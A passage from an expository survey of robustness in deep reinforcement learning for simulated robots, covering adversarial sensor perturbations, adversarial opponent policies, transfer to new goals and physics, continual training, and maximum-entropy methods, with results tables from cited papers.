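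Keeping commands steady can lower performance, because a policy that barely responds to small differences in its readings does little to correct small errors in its gait. On HalfCheetah, with a budget of 0.15, the penalised policy in the 2021 paper scored 3,632 with correct readings, about half of the 7,117 that ordinary PPO reached. On Hopper, the largest penalty weight lowered the score to 1,436.

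The ceiling also provides a guarantee, but only for the commands. In the video game Pong, which has a few discrete actions, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that no error within the budget would change any action in the tested episodes, which also guaranteed the score. A hopper's commands are continuous, and errors always shift them a little. Guaranteeing its return would require tracing the effects of every possible shift through the physics, which is impractical for all but the simplest bodies.

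### Training with an adversary

A more direct remedy is to falsify the readings during training. In the 2020 experiments, training failed when the critic attack was used to do this. Tested with correct readings, the hopper scored 174 if the attack had run on half of the training steps and 6 if it had run on all of them. A policy that hops well earns 6 points in about two time steps. Walker2d's returns were negative. Training probably failed because the policy received false readings before it had learned any gait.

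The collapse isn't inevitable. In the 2021 paper, a hopper trained with an older version of this method had a normal score of 2,755. Under the strongest attack, however, it scored 291, less than half of what ordinary PPO scored. Training only against weak attacks apparently does little to prepare a policy for strong ones.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the adversary by reinforcement learning. A second network reads the true state and outputs an error for each reading, which the program clips to the budget. PPO trains this network to minimize the robot's reward. The method needs no access to the policy's weights. It cut the return of policies trained with ordinary PPO from 5,687 to −872 on Ant and from 7,117 to −660 on HalfCheetah. The learned adversary made these robots run backwards, whereas Robust Sarsa had mostly brought them to a halt.

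The same adversary can also be used in training. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) alternates between updating the policy against the current adversary and updating the adversary against the current policy. The researchers also tried policies with memory, reasoning that a fixed adversary hides the true state, which a policy can estimate better from several readings than from one.

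An experiment in a small grid world supports this reasoning. An adversary that shifted the agent's reported position by one square made the agent hit a trap repeatedly. The policy was a simple table, so a neural network could not have caused these failures. A controller with eight memory states reached the goal almost as reliably as if there were no adversary.

The next table gives the lowest return that any attack achieved. For each method, the researchers trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

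| Task | PPO | PPO with memory | Penalty | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

Memory alone did little to improve robustness. ATLA without memory was less robust than the penalty on all four tasks, although the paper's text describes it as better on Hopper and Walker2d. Combining ATLA, memory and the penalty gave the best results on all four tasks, by a wide margin on Ant. This suggests that the network's roughness and the choice of gait are separate weaknesses that need separate remedies.

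Learned adversaries can also stop improving. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, warns that an adversary rewarded only for lowering the motion policy's expected return may stay weak, and that the policy may adapt too closely to it. The paper therefore adds a separate reward for causing safety failures.

### Stronger tests in 2026

Andam and colleagues tested each method with 2,328 trained attackers per task. They used Robust Sarsa, the learned adversary from 2021 and a newer learned attack called PA-AD, each with many settings. Attacking one method on one task took about 1,400 processor-hours, while training a policy took two to three hours.

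Their own methods adjust the weight of the penalty during training. The weight rises if the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen share of the return, and falls otherwise. One version, RaC-SA, uses the penalty described above. Another, RaC-Radial, adds a term that evaluates the policy under the worst command probabilities an error could cause. The table compares the fixed penalty with the more robust of these two versions on each task.

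| Task | Fixed penalty: correct readings | Fixed penalty: strongest attack | Adjusted weight: correct readings | Adjusted weight: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,617 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,585 | 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |

On Walker2d, the return fell from 6,129 to 401 under attack, although the same kind of penalty had kept it above 2,000 in both earlier papers. The use of more attackers may explain part of the difference. The choice of policy may explain more, since Andam and colleagues first selected policies that scored well with correct readings, and this walker was much faster than the earlier ones. Its returns under attack also varied greatly between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 2,100.

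Adjusting the weight does not guarantee that losses stay within the chosen limit. The Hopper policy was trained with a limit of 20 per cent but lost 43 per cent. Training relies on estimates and omits some terms of the bound to keep the updates from becoming too cautious. The results are also interquartile means, which exclude the worst episodes and are therefore an odd choice for a worst-case test.

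Hopper remains the hardest of these tasks. Across the three papers, no method kept its return above 1,800 under the strongest attack with a budget of 0.075, although hoppers with correct readings often score about 3,500.

### Opponents that win by lying down

An adversary can influence a policy's observations without access to its sensors if the policy observes the adversary. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied two-player games between simulated robots in MuJoCo. In one game, a humanoid runner has to reach a finish line and another humanoid has to block it. Each robot observes its own body and the position of its opponent's joints, so the blocker can change the runner's observations by moving, even though the runner's readings are accurate.

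The victims were existing policies that had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. The researchers froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it with PPO for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. In the running game, the new blocker won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

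To check the cause, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position.

| Runner | Loses to the normal blocker | Loses to the adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see the opponent | 78% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker, but the adversarial blocker could almost never beat it. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, and had learned nothing useful about blocking.

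Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of these games, so the runner coped well with most unfamiliar positions. It failed against particular positions that the blocker's training had searched for, much as Hopper copes with random sensor errors but not with deliberately chosen ones. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such random and motionless opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the victim in that game was less robust to begin with.

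The attack was weaker where the adversary had to stay upright. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of games. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normal opponents did. It did much worse in sumo between four-legged ants. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions, 15 for an ant compared with 24 for a humanoid. Ants are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of joint positions.

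Further training against the adversary reduced its win rate in the running game to around 10 per cent. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to beat a normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this, and the normal blocker then won 57 per cent of games. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. The new adversaries won by tripping the runner, so the retraining seems to have removed the confusion but left the more ordinary weakness of being easy to trip.

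The later paper *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prevents such contact by placing a simulated human and a robot on opposite sides of a road that neither can cross. The human can affect the robot only through what the robot observes. The paper trains three adversarial humans against each of five robots to measure how much reward the robots lose and whether an attack on one robot also works on the others.

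### Robots without an attacker

Most robots face no adversary, and independent sensor noise will almost never produce the same errors as one. Suppose the errors in Hopper's eleven readings are independent and uniform, and an attack needs each of them to exceed three quarters of the budget in the harmful direction. Each error has a one in eight chance of doing so. All eleven will do so together about once in 8.6 billion steps, or once in two years of continuous hopping, and only for 8 milliseconds. An adversary can also report impossible combinations of readings, such as a joint speed that contradicts the change in the joint's angle. On this view, a designer who accepts a slower gait to resist such attacks gains protection the robot will never use.

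But real sensor errors aren't always independent from one step to the next. A joint sensor with the wrong zero point gives the same error at every step, which is more like an adversary's steady push than like noise. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a more general reason to plan for an adversary: keeping a system safe under the worst-case uncertainty about its state. Gleave and colleagues also recommend adversarial policies for finding unexpected failures, even where nobody intends harm. Theirs exposed a weakness in the runner that hundreds of millions of steps of practice had not removed.

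Both arguments seem right about different kinds of error. The random test suits fast, independent noise, and ordinary policies often pass it. Neither test suits lasting errors, because random noise is too mild and a full attack is too well targeted. Adding a constant offset to every reading would be a sensible test between the two. Hopper has eleven readings, so setting each offset to +ε or −ε gives 2,048 combinations. Running one episode with each combination would take at most about two million steps, roughly as much simulation as a single PPO training run.

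## Moving a trained policy to a similar task

A new task changes what counts as success. For example, the robot may have to run at a different speed or in a different direction, or an arm may have to move a mug instead of a block. A policy that does badly on such a task is often said to generalise poorly, which can describe three different situations. The policy may have no input that reveals the new goal. It may receive the goal as an input, but with a value that never occurred in training. Or the experimenter may let it train further on the new task and measure how quickly it learns.

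### A goal the policy cannot see

Suppose a HalfCheetah policy has learned to run at 10 metres per second, which earns roughly 10,000 points in a standard episode. The new task is to run at 2 metres per second, and the reward at each step is

reward = −|speed − 2|

The policy's inputs are the same 17 numbers as before, and none of them contains the target speed. The policy therefore gives the same commands, and the robot still runs at 10 metres per second.

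| Behaviour | Reward per step | Return over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at 10 m/s | −8 | −8,000 |
| Runs backwards at 2 m/s | −4 | −4,000 |
| Stands still | −2 | −2,000 |
| Runs at 2 m/s | 0 | 0 |

The trained policy loses four times as many points as a cheetah that does nothing. Any policy that runs at 10 metres per second would get the same score, so the result follows from the set-up and is not evidence of poor learning. The cheetah passes through 2 metres per second whenever it accelerates from a standstill, but it was not trained to stay at that speed.

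Memory would not help a policy adapt to a new target speed either. A policy with memory can detect a heavier body, but a new target speed doesn't change how the body responds to actions, so the policy can't detect the new target from its observations.

A zero-shot test is therefore informative only if the policy can observe or infer the goal. Even then, to count as a transfer of skill, its score should beat those of both a policy that ignores the goal and a robot that stands still. If the policy trains further, the right comparison is a new policy with the same total amount of training.

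### Goals outside the training range

A goal-conditioned policy receives the goal g alongside the observation s, so it has the form π(command | s, g). One network can then perform many tasks, but only if g varies during training. Otherwise, the network can't learn how its commands should depend on g. Each unit in the first layer computes a sum that includes w·g + b, where w is the weight on the goal and b is a constant. With g fixed at 2, only the total 2w + b matters. The settings w = 0.5, b = 0 and w = −0.5, b = 2 both give 1, so they work equally well. But if g changes to 1, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 1.5, and the training data don't show which is right. The standard Pusher task has this problem because its goal is fixed.

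Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, ran this experiment on a cheetah with a target speed as an extra input. They trained SAC with the target fixed at 2, using ten policies per method and 64 test episodes per policy. The reward was a smooth version of the one above:

reward = 1 − √( 1 + (speed − target)² )

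Plain SAC got worse on targets between 0 and 2. A second group of policies, trained on targets that differed from 2 by only 0.1, did nearly as well over the whole range from 0 to 2 as they did at 2. This result fits the explanation above, since even a slight change in g lets the network learn which way its commands should change.

Their own method gets a similar benefit without running the simulator on any new target. It takes a recorded step and estimates what the reward would have been with a slightly different target. Suppose the cheetah ran at 1.5 with a target of 2, which earns −0.118. The slope of the reward with respect to the target is −0.447, so lowering the target to 1.9 should raise the reward by about 0.045, to −0.073, while the exact value is −0.077. The program trains on these adjusted steps as if they were real. For most targets, this did about as well as training on the nearby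 targets.

For targets above 2.6, however, plain SAC did best. This may be weak evidence of skill, because the reward penalizes missing these targets only lightly. A cheetah that ignores its goal and always runs at 2 loses 0.41 points per step when the target is 3, but 1.24 when the target is 0. Running faster than ever before is presumably also harder than running slower.

Chapman and colleagues also trained an ant to run in one direction and tested it in others. The reward is the ant's speed in the requested direction, so an ant that ignores the request and keeps running at speed v earns

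v × cos(angle between the old and new directions)

An ant that keeps running in its original direction earns half its reward when the goal direction changes by 60 degrees, nothing at 90 degrees and negative reward beyond that. An ant that keeps half its return at 60 degrees has therefore shown no transfer. In a related task, where the ant had to reach a point, both remedies beat plain SAC at every goal angle tested. A new direction can also require movements that the policy has never made, as with the swimmer that could not turn towards a new heading.

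### New objects for an arm and a finger

Meta-World is a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm in MuJoCo. In *Learning Action Translator for Meta Reinforcement Learning on Sparse-Reward Tasks*, Guo, Wu and Lee (2022) took a policy that moves a cylinder to a goal and tested it unchanged on moving a mug to a coffee machine. Each step with the object in the right place earned a reward of 1. The policy scored 0 because the arm had trouble grasping the mug.

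People designed the cylinder policy by hand, so this failure is not specific to reinforcement learning. A hand-designed controller can evidently be fitted to one object just as closely as a learned one.

Guo and colleagues then trained a translator to adjust the old policy's commands. Suppose that in some state the old command would have moved the cylinder and the arm into a certain next state. The translator looks for a command that brings about the same next state with the mug. To train it, they first learn a model F of how the new task responds to commands, and then minimise

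−log F( next state in the old task | current state, translated command )

With the translator, the score on the mug task rose from 0 to 396, and the arm's path looked much like its path with the cylinder. So the old policy's plan was still useful, and mainly the commands needed to change. The translator needs data from the new task, so the transfer is not zero-shot.

The same method helped less when the robot's body had changed. An ant policy trained with TD3 scored 56 after one leg was disabled, and 208 when its commands were translated. Commands to the other three legs cannot fully make up for the disabled one. On a cheetah with altered armature (added motor inertia), translation raised the score from 2,355 to 2,937. All the translated scores are averages of three runs.

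A much larger study found policies that coped with new objects without any adjustment. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) trained 11,520 policies for a simulated robot finger with three joints to either reach a cube or push it to a goal. This robot is not one of the MuJoCo benchmarks. A separately trained network compressed each camera image into ten numbers for the policy. In training, the cube had one of four colours and appeared in a new place each episode.

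When a sphere replaced the cube in the reaching task, every policy came within 5 centimetres of it on average. The mean success score, which measures how much of the distance to the object the finger covers, was 95 per cent. When the sphere also had colours that the image network had never seen, almost 70 per cent of the policies still came that close. The researchers also tried 50 selected policies on a real robot with green and blue cubes, without further training, and about 80 per cent placed the finger within 5 centimetres of the cube.

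This meets the test for real transfer, because the object moves every episode and the finger could not find it without using the image. But the transfer is fairly easy. Reaching a sphere takes the same movement as reaching a cube in the same place, so only the image had changed. The positions had varied throughout training, so they weren't a new challenge. The finger also can't fall over, so a slightly wrong command does much less harm than it would to a hopper. Pushing a sphere would be a harder test because a sphere rolls.

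### Learning to adapt in a few episodes

Meta-learning trains a policy on many tasks so that a few episodes are enough to adapt it to another. The best-known method is MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which searches for good starting weights. Landolfi, Thomas and Ma (2019), in *A Model-based Approach for Sample-efficient Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it adapts to a new task:

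new weights = θ + α · ∇J(θ)

Here θ is the set of starting weights, ∇J(θ) is the direction that raises the return on the new task fastest, and α is the step size.

In each round of meta-training, the program picks a batch of tasks, such as 40 different target speeds. It runs the policy on each task and computes the weights that one adaptation step would produce. Then it changes θ to increase the returns after that step, without counting the returns before it.

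A toy example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a policy consists of a single number θ, its speed, and earns −(θ − g)² when the target is g, which can be 1 or −1. With α = 0.25, one gradient step moves θ halfway to the target. If θ starts at 1, it earns 0 when the target is 1, but when the target is −1, one step only brings it to 0, where it earns −1. The average after adaptation is therefore −0.5. If θ starts at 0, one step brings it to within 0.5 of either target, so it earns −0.25 in both cases.

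Real gaits may not have a midpoint like this. Landolfi and colleagues point out that if the best policies for different tasks are very different, there may be no single set of weights within a few steps of all of them. This could be true of running forwards and running backwards.

Their alternative is to carry over a learned model of the physics instead of a policy. For each new task, the program trains a policy from random weights inside the model, using the new reward, and then continues training with a little experience from the simulator. This method beat MAML on all eight groups of tasks, often before the new policy had taken any steps in the simulator. Its training used about 0.4 million steps of experience, compared with 80 million for MAML.

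Other tests used goals outside the training range. A cheetah trained on target speeds from 0 to 2 had to run at speeds from −2 to 0, and an ant trained on 0 to 3 had to run at −3 to 0. The model-based method still had some advantage over MAML, but the method did much worse when the body changed. An ant with a disabled leg earned a reward of about 400, compared with about 1,000 for an intact ant.

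Landolfi and colleagues call the adaptation inside the model zero-shot because it needs no new experience. But the policy is new, and only the learned physics carries over. That seems the right thing to keep when only the goal changes, since the cheetah's body responds to commands in the same way whatever its target speed. The program still needs the new reward formula.

Other meta-learning methods leave the weights unchanged and give the policy a kind of memory. In the version by Guo and colleagues, a second network takes the last few states and commands and produces a short summary, which the policy receives as an extra input. The summary can reveal a heavier body or a weaker joint, but it could reveal a hidden goal only if it also included past rewards.

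The paper compares several methods on unfamiliar bodies, with rewards that arrive only after long delays. PEARL, an established method of this kind, scored 1,756 on hoppers of new sizes, −19 on cheetahs with new armatures and 3.5 on ants with a disabled leg. The paper's own method, which adds the command translator to training, scored 1,915, 2,072 and 282 on the same three tasks.

These gaps arise partly because learning from delayed rewards is hard. With rewards every 500 steps on the cheetah with changing armature, the full method scored 1,777 after one million steps, and the version without the translator scored 579. With rewards every 200 steps, the full method scored 2,252 and the version without the translator scored 2,583. The established methods also did well on MuJoCo tasks with ordinary rewards, so PEARL's low scores here don't mean it can't adapt.

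### Training on after the floor changes

The simplest way to adapt a trained policy is to keep training it. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026) trained SAC on three HalfCheetah environments in turn, which differed in gravity and other physical parameters. They compared it with a method that stores small networks for each set of physics it detects and never trains them again. SAC, which kept updating a single policy, reached higher returns.

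Adapting can reduce performance when nothing has changed. *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics* (2026) compares ordinary SAC with a version that adapts as it runs, on a simulated cheetah with increasing friction.

| Friction | SAC | SAC with online adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6,540 | 5,046 |
| 4 times normal | 5,358 | 5,261 |
| 7 times normal | 3,396 | 5,022 |
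| 10 times normal | 3,054 | 3,777 |

The adaptive version is worth using only if friction rises well above four times its normal value. At normal friction, it scores about 1,500 points lower than the non-adaptive version.

Testing whether earlier training helps requires a comparison group of policies trained from scratch. Lillo and Cheney (2026) included such a group in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*. They trained PPO at five friction levels in turn, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and then repeated all five, training for one million steps at each of the ten stages. One group of policies continued training from stage to stage, and another started from random weights each time. The scores are returns divided by a reference value (5,000 for HalfCheetah, 3,000 for Hopper and 4,000 for Walker2d) and capped at 1.

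| Body | New policy at each visit | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.234 | 0.379 |
| Hopper | 0.618 | 0.603 |
| Walker2d | 0.264 | 0.883 |

The walker seems to benefit greatly from its earlier training, but by the end of a visit the continued policies had trained for 5.5 million steps on average, while the new policies had trained for one million. One million steps is half of what Chen and colleagues give PPO, so the new policies may not have had time to learn to walk. A fairer control would give them 5.5 million steps at a single friction level. Without that control, the result shows that earlier training helps when time at the new friction level is short, but not that a million steps at another level help as much as a million at the new one.

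The Hopper result is more surprising. The continued policies had on average over five times as much practice as the new ones but did no better. The small difference between them is within the margin of error, so it is not clear evidence that earlier training slows learning. It does suggest that practice on one floor helped very little on the next. The learning curves show that the continued policies' performance often dropped sharply when the friction changed, and Hopper's strict tilt limit leaves little room for a gait that doesn't quite suit the new floor.

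Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Some units stop responding and the weights grow large, though Lillo and Cheney note that no single mechanism fully explains it. Researchers often study the effect by training a simulated ant on a floor whose friction changes. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the friction coefficient is redrawn every 2 million steps from a log-uniform distribution between 0.02 and 2, so half of the floors have a coefficient below 0.2 and are extremely slippery. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) uses the same range but changes the floor every 20 million steps, over 400 million steps in total. Lillo and Cheney's hoppers trained for only 10 million steps, so loss of plasticity is probably not the main reason for their result.

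### What happens to the old skill

Further training changes the weights that produced the old gait, so a policy can lose its old skill while it learns a new one. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Lillo and Cheney used the same scale as above to measure how scores on earlier floors changed after training on later ones.

| Body | New policy at each visit | Continued training | Archive of policies |
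|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −0.002 | +0.036 | +0.051 |
| Hopper | −0.540 | −0.581 | −0.179 |
| Walker2d | −0.094 | −0.395 | +0.215 |

The continued walkers lost 0.395, nearly half of their average score of 0.883. The cheetahs lost nothing, but they had not learned to run very well.

The continued hoppers' loss of 0.581 probably reflects how badly a hopper trained on one floor does on another. The loss is large enough to look like almost complete forgetting, but the hoppers that started afresh on every floor show nearly the same drop, and they had no earlier skill to forget. If so, the continued hoppers mostly replaced one narrow gait with another rather than forgetting a general skill.

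The last column shows Lillo and Cheney's method, which keeps many policies instead of one. After each visit, the program makes small random changes to the trained policy's weights and stores an archive of around 256 versions that still perform well but move differently. When the floor changes, it briefly tries a few of them and resumes training from one that adapts well. This method preserved old skills best on all three bodies, but the continued policies had higher average scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Filling and searching the archive also takes extra simulation.

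The highest-scoring policy on the old task is not always the best one to start from. In Lillo and Cheney's main experiments, which used small grid-world puzzles, another good policy from the archive did better on the new task than the old task's top scorer in 35.5 per cent of task pairs.

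## Random actions and multiple solutions as protection

A trained policy usually has only one way of doing its task. In Pusher, the arm pushes the cylinder to the goal along the route that earns the most reward, and training doesn't reward it for learning other routes. If someone puts a block on that route, the policy keeps pushing the cylinder into the block. It may have tried other routes early in training, but training has since made the actions needed for those routes very unlikely.

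One remedy is to reward the policy for keeping its actions random, so that it keeps using several routes. Another is to train several policies that solve the task in different ways, then choose one that still works after conditions change.

### Paying for randomness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the family that SAC belongs to, adds a bonus for policy entropy to the reward at every step:

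J_ent(π, P, r) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here aₜ is the command at step t, and H is the entropy of the policy's choice, which is the average of −ln π(a|s). A policy that always picks the same one of four commands has an entropy of 0, and one that picks each with equal probability has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The entropy weight α is the reward added per unit of entropy.

The best policy under this objective chooses each command with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the total reward plus entropy bonus that follows the command. Suppose the arm can push the cylinder left or right around the middle of the table, and left is worth one point more. The policy goes right 0.7 per cent of the time with α = 0.2, 27 per cent with α = 1, and 45 per cent with α = 5. A small entropy weight therefore leaves the policy with practically one route, even though the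 other is almost as good.

### The robustness theorem

Researchers had long suspected that this bonus makes policies robust. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a version of the claim. For an episode of T steps, positive rewards and α = 1, their theorem is

min over P̃ of J_ent(π, P̃, r) ≥ T · exp( J_ent(π, P, r̄) )

r̄ = (1/T) · ln r + H(next state | state, command)

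The left side is the policy's lowest score across a certain set of dynamics P̃. The right side involves only the training dynamics P, so training can raise it without simulating a changed robot. A corollary gives the same lower bound for the return without the entropy bonus when an adversary can also alter the reward.

The logarithm makes the new reward r̄ pessimistic. Without the entropy terms, the right side is T times the geometric mean of the rewards. Four steps that earn 4 points each give 16, the same as their sum. Steps that earn 7, 7, 1 and 1 also add up to 16, but four times their geometric mean is only 10.6. Training on r̄ therefore favours steady rewards over a mixture of very good and very bad steps. The other term in r̄ rewards the policy for visiting states where the outcome of a command is already random, which makes the policy harder for an adversary to exploit.

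The set contains every P̃ for which

average over runs of Σₜ ln ∬ P(s′|s, a) / P̃(s′|s, a) da ds′ ≤ ε

The sum is large when a transition that was common in training is unlikely under P̃. For discrete commands, the budget ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy. Over 100 steps, the budget is at least 69 for a policy that picks evenly between two commands and at least 139 for one that picks evenly among four. Because the limit applies to the average, an adversary can make large changes in a few states, as an obstacle would, or small changes everywhere.

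Ordinary SAC training on MuJoCo doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It uses r instead of r̄, and Eysenbach and Levine point out that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on. Computing r̄ also requires some knowledge of how random the dynamics are. The theorem assumes that this randomness has finite entropy, but a MuJoCo step is deterministic, and the entropy of a deterministic continuous outcome is minus infinity. In the paper's example, the adversary can shift the next state only if it also makes the dynamics noisier, whereas a heavier torso shifts the next state without adding noise. The theorem gives a reason to expect some robustness from entropy, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular hopper.

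*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that this approach can offer at most a lower bound, because no bonus that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics can exactly equal the loss under the worst dynamics in a set. If every step earns one point, the return is the same under all dynamics, so the worst-case loss is zero for every policy. The bonus would then have to be zero too, and since it doesn't depend on the reward, it would have to be zero in every task.

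### An obstacle that was not there in training

To test the theorem's prediction, Eysenbach and Levine trained SAC on the standard Pusher task with an entropy weight of 0.01, and again with a weight of 0.00001, which practically removes the entropy bonus. At test time they placed three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, between the puck and the goal. The policy trained with almost no bonus nearly always pushed the puck into the blocks. The policy trained with the larger bonus pushed the puck along many routes, and a fair share of them went around the blocks.

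Another test moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Policies trained with different entropy weights did about equally well without this disturbance, but only the policy trained with the largest entropy weight could handle large displacements.

In a peg-insertion task, a program searched for the worst hole position. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that both failed. When body masses were changed in other tasks, SAC with a large entropy weight did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness, over five seeds.

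One of the tests is close to circular. It scores policies on four benchmark tasks under the worst-case reward, r − ln π(a|s). The average of −ln π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, so this score is the same quantity that maximum-entropy training maximises. SAC is trained this way, so its win is unsurprising.

Adding noise to a policy after training is simpler but doesn't have the same effect. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy moved precisely while passing some costly regions and more randomly afterwards, so it often got around a new L-shaped wall. An ordinary policy with constant noise could also get around the wall, but only by straying into the costly regions.

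### Random steps or different routes

Random actions may not take a robot far from its usual path if the randomness is independent at each step. If each of 100 steps moves a puck 1 millimetre to a random side, most of the steps cancel out and the puck typically ends up about 10 millimetres off course, compared with 100 millimetres if every step went to the same side. To take a different route, the policy has to respond to an early deviation by continuing on that side.

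Ashlag and colleagues argue that policy entropy usually spreads a robot's movements around one dominant path, and propose rewarding the entropy of the states it visits instead. Their program compares each state with the others in the batch and pays a bonus of

ln( 1 + distance to the k-th nearest other state )

A state far from the others earns more, so the policy has a reason to spread its runs over the whole table.

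They tested this with PPO on Pusher, adding a wall between the puck and the goal at test time. They used 25 seeds and 200 episodes per policy, and gave each method the largest bonus that lowered normal performance by less than 5 per cent. The policies trained with state entropy (plus a little policy entropy, for stability) reached the goal substantially more often than those trained with policy entropy alone. In a grid world, state entropy also worked clearly better when a large wall blocked part of the grid. When small obstacles were scattered evenly, both kinds of entropy helped, and policy entropy worked slightly better.

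This doesn't contradict the earlier Pusher result. Eysenbach and Levine compared policy entropy with almost no entropy, whereas Ashlag and colleagues compared it with an alternative. The two studies also used different algorithms and obstacles.

State entropy is harder to estimate. With n runs, the error in the average return shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The error in the state entropy shrinks like n^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions, so halving it takes 2^D times as many runs, or 2,048 times as many for all eleven of Hopper's readings. In practice, programs measure the entropy of only a few chosen quantities. Even so, with four runs per estimate, state entropy's advantage over policy entropy on Pusher was no longer clear, although the normal scores hardly changed.

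### Noise that keeps a policy away from the edge

Randomness can also protect a policy that has only one route, by favouring a safer one. In a standard example, an agent in a grid world walks along a cliff to a target, and 10 per cent of its moves are in a random one of four directions. Along the edge, it has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at each step, or about 22 per cent over ten steps. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, the edge path loses about 22 points on average, while a path one row further from the cliff adds only two steps.

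Whether the agent learns the detour depends on the algorithm, even with the same amount of random exploration. SARSA estimates the value of the agent's actual behavior, including random moves, so it learns the safer path. Q-learning estimates the value of each move as if the agent would choose perfectly from then on, so it ignores the risk of later random moves and learns to walk along the edge.

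Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that an entropy bonus, like SARSA's noise, tends to keep a policy away from danger. A policy that must never fall can only randomise over safe moves, so its entropy in any state is at most the logarithm of their number. This limit is 1.39 in the open, where four moves are safe, and 1.10 at the cliff edge, where three are, so the policy earns a smaller bonus near the edge. A larger entropy weight moved the path further from the cliff and made it longer.

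This protection remains when the randomness is switched off. Massiani and colleagues found in tests that policies that always choose their most likely command stayed safe under stronger command noise than in training. They also proved that a large enough penalty for failing gives nearly the same result as forbidding failure, so one can use ordinary algorithms such as SAC.

Hopper's tilt limit also acts as a cliff, so a policy with noisy commands should do better by staying further from it. The same effect could explain part of the gap between the SAC and PPO policies for the Minitaur, because without an entropy bonus, PPO can make its commands less random as it improves.

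### Tasks that need precise commands

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) showed that an entropy bonus can also lead a policy away from the right solution. In the paper's smallest example, the policy first chooses between a good state and a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 point and all others lose 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1 point.

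The right choice is plainly the good state followed by a number near zero. But with α = 1, the entropy bonus reverses the ranking:

| State | Reward | Entropy of the best choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Bad | −1 | ln 2 = 0.69 | −0.31 |

The entropy of a continuous choice is negative when the range is narrower than 1. The freedom to choose any number in the bad state outweighs the two points lost by going there. SAC learned to go to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good one. SAC did so because the bad state is the best choice under the objective it maximises, not because it explored poorly. The bad state stops being the best choice once α falls below about 0.87.

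Zhang and colleagues generalised the example by showing that any task can be given extra states that leave the truly best policy unchanged but make the maximum-entropy policy arbitrarily bad. They then looked for the same effect in control problems, using five seeds for each. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor and controlling a small four-legged robot. It did better on Hopper, balancing a two-link arm and getting around a wall. SAC learned quickly on a simplified quadrotor but always failed when it had to control all four rotors.

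SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so this comparison is weak evidence. A modified SAC that trained a second critic without the entropy bonus, and used it wherever the two critics' estimates differed greatly, provides better evidence. This change corrected most of the bad behaviour on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Letting SAC tune a single entropy weight for all states helped on some of the difficult tasks, but SAC still did not beat PPO.

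None of these experiments changed the task after training, so they don't refute the finding that entropy helps with obstacles and displaced pucks. Entropy seems to help when many different commands work, as on Pusher's open table, and to do harm when only a narrow range works. This makes the entropy weight hard to choose, because Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only with fairly large weights, and a large weight also makes the bad state attractive in the example above.

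### Entropy and noisy sensors

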